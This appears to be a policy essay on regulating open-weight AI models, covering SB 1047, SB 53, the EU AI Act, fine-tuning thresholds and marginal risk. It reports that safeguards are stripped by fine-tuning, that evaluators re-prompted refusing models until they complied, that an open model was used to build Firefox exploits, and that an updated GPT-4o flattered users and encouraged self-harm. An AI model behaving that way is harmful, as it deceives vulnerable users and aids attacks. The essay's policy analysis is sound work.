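OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not disclose the details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It said in a public statement that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires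 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three gave their account in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

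Outsiders can't tell which version is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and Wang has confirmed that she had access to the email account, though that doesn't settle whether she misused it. But OpenAI has published no evidence that would let anyone check its version. Whatever the reason, the company removed these people, so they shouldn't be counted as researchers who left in search of stricter or looser laws.

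The dismissals may still affect where others choose to work. The three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up, and a researcher who worries about this might prefer an employer, or a state, that offers more protection. California's SB 53 offers some by prohibiting frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over them at work. METR is none of these, so if Korbak is right about why he lost his job, SB 53 might not have protected him, even though he was talking to an evaluator that his employer had brought in.

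## Why duties of control are hard to apply to open-weight models

A developer can shut down a model only if it still controls that model, wherever the developer is based. Many proposed safety duties assume this control. A company has it when it runs a model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet, but gives up most of it when it publishes the weights.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

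A duty to be able to shut a model down is hard to apply to open-weight models because developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them using the copies they already had.

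Requests to a downloaded copy of a model never reach the developer, so the developer can't see how people use it. This undermines any duty to monitor use, and the developer can report only the incidents it hears about from journalists, researchers or the police. Harm is also harder to trace back to a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hosted service can label everything it generates, but people running their own copies can leave the labels out.

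A company can fix a fault in a hosted model for everyone at once, but an improved version of an open-weight model helps only if people choose to install it. Ordinary software has the same problem, but most people want security updates, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack doesn't want a version that refuses more requests.

Other people can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to adapt it to medical records might weaken its safeguards by accident, because even harmless training data can have this effect. According to Casper and colleagues, people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A duty to prevent misuse would therefore partly require developers to control what strangers do with the weights.

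The developer loses control only of the copies that others have downloaded. If it also runs its own chatbot, it can still monitor, update and switch off the copy behind that chatbot. It can also take down the download page, which makes new copies harder to get. The largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of open models at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

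### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 dated 8 April 2024 took little account of these differences. It required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" until they had determined that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be almost any individual or organisation. A derivative model could be any modified or unmodified copy, or a combination of the model with other software. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, even if the stranger had thoroughly retrained it.

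In May, the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group asked how a developer could shut down a model that a third party had already downloaded. It also criticised the exemption from this duty, which it thought few models, if any, would qualify for. A model counted as hazardous even if its dangerous abilities appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it, and the group said fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model". It wanted lawmakers to limit developers' duties to cases where the developers had control.

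The objection to the shutdown clause was right about the wording, because nothing in the April text clearly limited the duty to copies that a developer held. thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that lawmakers had only ever meant those copies. Wiener gave the same assurance and promised to clarify the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

On 5 June lawmakers limited the clause to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a standard licence that was not individually negotiated. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a simpler rule, under which a developer would have to be able to shut down only the derivatives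 it controlled. The committee added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model, so the models people download would not need to contain a kill switch. In the final text, the requirement to be able to shut down the original model also applied only where the developer controlled it.

The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, organised by the free-market think tank R Street, warns that developers could face liability "for actions beyond their control". The coalition accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

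Correcting the shutdown clause did not fully answer this complaint, because other duties in the final bill still covered copies the developer had released.

| Duty in the final bill | Did it cover copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Protect the model against unauthorised access and unsafe modification | No |
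| Take reasonable care that people can trace harm back to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes |
| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, including risks from modified copies |

The last three duties applied before release, when the developer still had control. But to meet them, the developer had to predict what other people would do with the model, and its safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, but the developer could not avoid the problem that way, because the California Legislature voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to people in exchange for the right to use a model.

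The limit on incident reporting probably went too far. Unlike shutting down a model, reporting an incident requires only knowledge of it, not control of the model. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had happened, so the bill would not have punished ignorance. Yet if a researcher had shown a developer that criminals were using a modified copy of its model to attack hospitals, the developer would not have had to tell the state. thezvi complained that open-weight developers were getting an exception that undermined the purpose of the rule.

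The AI Alliance still supported a veto after these changes. It cited "undue burdens" on open-source development but did not name the clauses it meant.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Lawmakers also had to decide when a modified model stops being the original developer's responsibility. Under the April text it never did, because every model counted as a derivative unless it was trained entirely independently. The 5 June version set a threshold at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Later that month, the committee proposed a fixed amount instead, 3×10²⁵ operations. The August amendments added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuners became developers of a new covered model, with a developer's duties, only if they passed both thresholds.

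Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $150 million to train. One firm spends $8 million fine-tuning a copy, and another spends $12 million. In thezvi's short summary, the original developer is responsible for the $8 million model and the second firm for the $12 million one. But the second firm is responsible only if it also meets the computing threshold, which it probably would not have done at 2024 prices.

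Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, roughly estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices, 3×10²⁵ operations would cost $21 million to $33 million. The firm spending $12 million could not buy that many, so the original developer would still be responsible for the modified model. The firm would take over responsibility only if the price of 10²⁶ operations fell to about $40 million.

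Supporters clearly intended the original developer to remain responsible for the $8 million model. But the final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, the $8 million model was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. A court might have read the clause according to its purpose, or held that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

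| Cost of fine-tuning | Computing power used | Who has the developer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Less than 3×10²⁵ operations | The original developer, though the literal wording leaves a gap |
| $12 million | Less than 3×10²⁵ operations | The original developer |
| $12 million | At least 3×10²⁵ operations | The firm that fine-tuned the model |

Under SB 1047, the state would have had to show that the original developer had broken one of its duties, and harm from a modified model would have counted only if the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway. Much would have depended on what the modification added, as in the tort cases over modified products.

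The original developer could remain responsible for a model even after others had done a great deal of work on it. Calvin points out that a firm had to reach the fine-tuning threshold by itself. If three firms modified the same model one after another and each spent $6 million, none of them would become its developer, and the original developer could be responsible for a model on which others had spent $18 million. This worry is realistic because open-weight models often pass through several organisations in different countries, which, as Casper and colleagues observe, makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

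The original developer would remain responsible for a fine-tuned model until someone had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that the developer could guarantee the model's safety after so much fine-tuning. It estimated from OpenAI's documentation that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a change in behaviour is much less than a new ability to cause a catastrophe, but it does show that the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is.

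Ending the original developer's responsibility after any fine-tuning at all would be worse than setting a high threshold. thezvi argued that it would mean having no rules for open models, because a developer could add easily removed safeguards and have no further responsibility once somebody removed them. A high threshold at least keeps responsibility with whoever paid for most of the model's abilities. The fixed threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations would have become more favourable to original developers as models grew, since it is 30 percent of 10²⁶ but only 3 percent of 10²⁷. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $10 million minimum.

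### Whether duties should follow knowledge and control

The AI Alliance's 2024 request has since become a more general principle. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control" instead of broadly requiring developers to monitor and control what happens downstream. One of his examples is a 2025 California law that requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central user accounts. Lawmakers responded with a revision that excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater does not want to exempt open projects from regulation altogether.

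The principle works well for shutdown and monitoring. The age-check example is less helpful for catastrophic harm. If a small Linux project does not check ages, companies with central accounts can still check the ages of most users. But when a developer publishes a model that can help someone design a pathogen, no other company can undo the release.

Critics of the principle reply that a developer still has full control over the model when it chooses to publish, so lawmakers can require all developers to test before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) supports this view, arguing that irreversibility makes every action before release "all the more important". Tse and colleagues want further precautions to start at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Their view is somewhat more persuasive because Z.AI, a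 Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework.

Such testing is already possible, at least for a large company. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model nonetheless scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. These tests can show what experts can do with a model now, but people may keep copies for years while methods of modifying them improve.

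Slater's principle and the critics' reply are more compatible than they seem. The principle supports a duty to test before release, because that is when the developer has the most control over the model and knows more about it than anyone else. After release, the principle supports only what the developer can still do, such as reporting incidents it learns about, warning users and ending further distribution.

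A testing duty that applies equally to everyone can still restrict open models more. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model in an attack, and a hosted version's filters and account checks stop 990 of them. If the developer published the weights and 300 of the 1,000 had the computing power to run the model, the number getting help would rise from 10 to 300. Tests might find the same abilities in both versions, but only the hosted release might be a reasonable risk.

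The developer could offer hosted access first and publish the weights later if it found no serious misuse. This would give it time to learn how people use the model, but would not help if the model's abilities were too dangerous to publish at all. In that case, the law would restrict open release without mentioning it. The restriction is defensible if the extra risk from publishing is real, though lawmakers would also have to weigh that risk against the benefits.

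### Safeguards that stay in the model

This conflict would be less severe if developers could build lasting safeguards into the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some of them on data without text on potentially dangerous biology. These filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models with existing safeguards added after the main training. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so filtering is not enough by itself.

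The filtering required less than 1 percent of the computing power used in training. At that rate, filtering the data for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train would cost less than $1 million, and a developer would struggle to argue that reasonable care did not require it. The cost could be higher, since the filters also removed many harmless documents. The experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models, which might need more extensive filtering.

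Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, possibly because of how the researchers implemented it. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be least useful against cyberattacks, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective in specialised biological models, but that its effect did not last when someone deliberately tried to reverse it.

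Another approach is to train the finished model to resist later changes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls such methods promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". It also points out that people can get around the safeguards on heavily protected closed models, so it would be unfair to compare these methods with a perfect safeguard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have begun to use tamper-resistant methods, but it is uncertain how well these work against real attacks. Casper and colleagues expect that, at best, they will make harmful changes too laborious for most people.

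A law can therefore reasonably require developers to use good safeguards, but not to guarantee that the safeguards will last. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care allowed for this limit, though its stricter ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk might not have.

### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. The act waives both duties if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or requires the largest companies to get separate permission does not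 count as free and open-source. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Meta reported using 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. That is well below SB 1047's threshold but above the EU AI Act's original threshold for systemic risk, so a new open-source model trained with that much computation would face the stricter European duties. Its provider would have to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

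The EU's voluntary code of practice adapts some of these duties to open weights. A company that signs the code must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or securely deletes them. To find serious incidents, it can search media reports, research papers and incident databases. This suits open models better than SB 1047's reporting rule, because developers report what they can learn about copies they don't control.

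One power in the act still assumes that providers control their models. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The provider of an open-weight model could stop distributing it but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The Commission's guidelines also say that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as its provider after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the model that cost $150 million to train, the threshold would be about $50 million of fine-tuning if computing prices stayed the same. The $8 million and $12 million firms would both fall well below it.

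The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, follows Slater's principle more closely. It largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but it does not face the fines that manufacturers do. Most of the act's duties apply from December 2027.

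Stewards can have lighter duties because the act places heavier ones on manufacturers. A company that sells a router containing open-source code must check the code and provide security updates. A supplier that sells hospitals a product built on an open-weight model could take on similar duties. But someone who downloads the weights to plan an attack isn't selling a product and doesn't intend to follow the rules. In that case, the original developer may be the last law-abiding organisation able to prevent the harm, and it can do so only before it publishes the weights.

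## Whether binding rules would reduce open releases, and at what cost

A developer that fears being liable for copies it can't control can easily avoid the risk by keeping the weights private. Opponents of SB 1047 therefore predicted that the law would make open releases riskier and that large developers would stop making them. They expected startups, academics and safety researchers to lose access to models they could never afford to train, and many to turn to foreign models, mostly Chinese. Any step in this prediction could be wrong. For example, a law might worry developers a little but leave the supply of open models much as it was.

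### What supporters of open models want to protect

Fei-Fei Li gave the best-known version of the argument in an August 2024 commentary for *Fortune*. She predicted that SB 1047 would make developers "pull back and act defensively", because nobody can foresee every use of a model. She also thought people would hesitate to build on a model if its maker could shut it down. She expected universities to suffer most, since their students learn from open-weight models and have far less computing power than companies.

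The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. He was right, and lawmakers had added that limit two months before Li's essay appeared. Li also acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. Her remaining argument is that universities depend on models published by companies, and a company that fears liability may stop publishing them.

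Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, head the signatures on the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill in September 2024. The letter began with academics, but many of its 228 signatures came from founders and investors, and at least four people signed twice. It is a few sentences long and predicts that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" without explaining how. Some signatories' comments are more useful. Siddhartha Jain, a scientist at Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community relies on models that big organisations have trained, and that the bill would make it far too risky for those organisations to publish the weights. Gonzalez thought that AI safety research also needed open models.

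By the summer of 2026 the argument was about federal policy. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using such models. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies responded on 24 July with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

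The signatories argued that open weights let a small firm adapt an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argued that open weights let customers avoid depending on one supplier and make suppliers compete. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them on release. But they reasoned that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

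Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so both have a commercial interest in open release. Closed developers have the opposite interest, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter. OpenAI and Google nonetheless signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Signing committed them to little, since a company could oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", as the letter does, and still support compulsory testing before release.

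Even bodies worried about misuse list the benefits of open releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can keep their data on their own computers and that no provider can change or withdraw a model they have downloaded. Customers of closed models have no such guarantee. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for a while in 2026 because of the US government, according to Techdirt (2026). The developer of a closed model can also choose who gets access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models, but not the weights, according to The Next Web.

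Many of the most appealing examples of open models, however, are far too small for any of these laws to cover. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal.

### Whether legal risk makes developers close their models

A developer that gives a model away has a particular reason to fear liability, because it may have to pay for the harm while other people receive most of the benefit. Suppose a release would be worth $500 million to the public and $20 million to the developer, mostly through sales of related products. If the release also carried a 3 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and the developer had to pay for all of it, the developer's expected cost would be $30 million. The developer would keep the model closed, and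 society would lose a net benefit of $490 million. A company earning $300 million by selling the same model would accept the same risk.

This is a better argument than most made in 2024, but it assumes that a careful developer would still have to pay. Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable only if it had broken a duty. The $30 million therefore reflects doubt about what a court would consider reasonable, and a law that specified which tests and safeguards were enough would remove most of that doubt.

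In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley still expected "a significant burden" on open developers after the amendments. He said they cannot track changes to their models or make an off switch work, though the amendments had already addressed the off switch. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the people who build on their models.

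Developers' behaviour since then does little to support the prediction that law would make them stop open releases. Meta is the most instructive case because it was the leading American open-weight developer and then changed its policy twice in one year. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a "pivot" from its earlier strategy. The reasons were probably commercial. After critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and reorganised its laboratories. *Life After Llama* connects the new model with Meta's ambitions for its own products. Security may also have contributed, since Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

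In August Meta published a family of small models and promised to open a larger one. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones. Meta released the larger model's weights on 15 October with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). SB 53 was in force throughout this period, and Illinois had passed its own law in July. Because SB 53 was also in force when Meta closed its models, it does not explain either the closing or the reopening.

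Other delays had different causes. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, saying it could not take the weights back once they were released, and published the model in August. Alibaba continued to publish smaller models but kept its largest of that year, Qwen3-Max, closed, most likely to earn money from it. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it released the weights on 4 November 2026, the date it had promised (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

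Europe provides the best evidence for the objection. Meta blamed regulation when it refused to license its image-reading Llama models in the EU in 2024, and the terms for Llama 4 in April 2025 contained a similar exclusion. Meta still published both sets of weights for the rest of the world, so European law changed who had permission to use the models but did not prevent their release.

Several large American companies still publish weights. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, saying that its business customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Google's latest Gemma models have moved from a restrictive licence to a standard open-source one, and Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with much of their training data, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Commercial restrictions are common even among open releases.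 Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 both require large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with the developer, and both set the threshold at $20 million.

All of this happened under fairly mild laws. SB 53 has no general duty of care covering released copies, so we cannot infer from the record since January 2026 how Meta or Amazon would have behaved under SB 1047. In that period, competition and the chance of revenue have moved developers both toward and away from open releases, whereas legal risk has so far had no visible effect in the United States.

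### Who would lose access

If a stricter law persuaded the large American developers to stop releasing open models, users would still have the models already in circulation, because developers cannot recall them. That is a danger when someone is misusing a model, but it protects a startup that has built a product on one. The startup would still lose future improvements, and that loss would grow as its old model fell further behind.

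Price matters a lot to such companies. When AISI ran models through long simulated attacks on computer networks, each run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but that might not matter to a business with a simpler task. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, so for many of them open models complement closed ones rather than replace them.

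Academics would keep access to more open models than Li feared. Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, lists several model families released with their training data and code, which scientists need to trace a model's behaviour to its causes. These models are small by frontier standards. The largest OLMo 3 model took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train, about 1 percent of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53.

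The more serious loss would be to researchers who study behaviour that appears mainly in powerful models, such as recognising a safety test. Some of AISI's work requires access to model weights. A closed developer could let selected researchers examine a model's internals on the developer's computers, which may be the best compromise for the most dangerous models. But the developer would decide who got access, and might be slow to admit someone who had embarrassed it before.

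Users have already turned to Chinese models in large numbers. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many different models, and Mozilla found that in August 2026, seven of the ten models that handled the most text on the service were Chinese ones with open weights. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusual, since a large company with one supplier doesn't need such a service. But Lambert found a similar imbalance in quality. He wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American startup Reflection, more than 20 open-weight Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one in October.

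This supports the last step of the opponents' prediction, since people who wanted open weights did go to Chinese suppliers when American companies offered little. It also weakens their explanation, because no American law had restricted open releases when the shift happened.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of open models and the danger they pose both depend on how capable they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they trail closed models. He took an open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time, then found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any open-weight model, 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

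The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI used other tests, and both found open models further behind in cybersecurity than Kimi's overall score suggests.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, best open model | About 3 months |
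| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, best American open model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall, average | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that some open models were trained on material that resembles the public tests, which raised their scores. Closed developers also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

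A short gap between closed and open models makes open models more useful, because a business gives up only a few months of progress in exchange for lower prices and more control. It also makes them more dangerous, because if a closed model's developer blocks an attacker's account, the attacker may be able to download an equally capable model within months and use it unmonitored. AISI therefore describes the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. A hospital network that needs five months to replace its vulnerable systems would finish in time if the gap were six months, but would be exposed for two months if the gap were three.

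Epoch AI gives an example of how an attacker could use an open model. Developers of the Firefox browser often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix and work out how to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Safeguards in the open models that evaluators tested did little to hinder this kind of work. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI repeated the request until the model complied. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or criminal uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

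### Marginal risk, in 2024 and now

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds almost no risk if any microbiology textbook explains it too. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess marginal risk for open models. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse in a way that is hard to defend against. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed left out some of these steps.

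The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report that July. It compared open weights with closed models and with other technology, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open models then available. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

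The NTIA's method is still sound, but its conclusion was about the models of 2024. There is now much better evidence of marginal risk in cybersecurity. Working attacks on Firefox once required rare skills or a great deal of money, but now they cost $1,000. An open model can still add risk when a more capable closed model exists, because the closed model's developer may notice the attacker and cut him off. The evidence in biology is less clear. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on its biological tasks, but a model can do well on such tasks and still be of little help to a novice who can't keep cultures alive.

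The benefit of blocking a release also depends on which models are already openly available. Ergo's weights came out four weeks after those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score, so blocking Ergo would probably have prevented very little harm. But a model with a lower overall score can be better at a particular dangerous task, so a regulator would still need to test Ergo.

A more basic flaw in comparing each model with the last one is that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. Suppose each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by half a percentage point. A regulator who asked only what each release added might reasonably approve all ten, even though together they would raise the chance by five percentage points. The regulator also needs to compare each model with a fixed starting point, even if no single developer is responsible for the whole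 increase.

### Anthropic's position and Techdirt's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter of July 2026, and critics accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a longer statement for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals.

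Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would gain permanent military superiority through AI, a risk that did not depend on whether its models had open weights. His second fear was that criminals would misuse powerful models, which is harder to prevent when the weights are public. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He also wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

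He rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access would favour defenders. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best.

Techdirt, a technology policy blog, accepted that banning open models was wrong but thought Amodei's conditions would hinder them anyway. It asked what a crackdown on distillation would add, except protection from cheaper competitors, if tests can find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. It also doubted the accusation that Kimi K3 was a copy of Fable 5. Kimi K3 appeared only about five weeks after Fable 5, which supports this doubt. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, found it odd that companies sued for training on allegedly pirated books would complain that others had taken their models' outputs without permission.

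Techdirt is right that distillation has little to do with testing for misuse. But Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly because of his other fear, that China would overtake the United States, which testing does not address. One can reject this goal, or suspect that it suits Anthropic commercially, and still accept that the measure has a purpose.

Techdirt also worried that compulsory testing would become an expensive formality that only the largest companies could afford. Amodei's statement partly answers this, since he supported proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. A young company that publishes a frontier-level model would still have to pay for testing. If the tests cost $5 million, they would equal 5 percent of a $100 million training budget, a burden but hardly a prohibitive one. Waiting for an understaffed government evaluator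 could cost the company much more.

Techdirt based its security argument on the history of open-source software, in which many people examine the code and fix flaws faster than a single owner would. That argument works for flaws in the published product, but it is much weaker when the product helps people attack something else, such as a hospital's computers. Improving the model does not repair those computers, and attackers can keep the old version. Amodei also offered little evidence for his view, and wanted testing to settle the question.

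The July break-in at Hugging Face involved no open weights, as Mishcon de Reya pointed out. It therefore counts against the view that closed models are safe by default.

### Chinese models that are already downloadable

Opponents of domestic rules often question their value when anyone can download a powerful Chinese model. If the Chinese developer Moonshot sold its services to Californians, California could claim authority over it for much the same reason as over a laboratory in Austin. But the state might be unable to collect a penalty, because a company with no property or staff in the United States can ignore an American judgment, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

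Lawmakers can regulate American companies that host, run or use the models. Congress could make Chinese weights hard for ordinary businesses to obtain by binding Hugging Face and the big cloud providers, but someone planning an attack would get a copy elsewhere. A ban would therefore mostly affect law-abiding users, which is why Amodei thought it would not reduce misuse. The letter's signatories opposed a ban for other reasons, mainly that defenders need capable models and that restrictions could weaken competition. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

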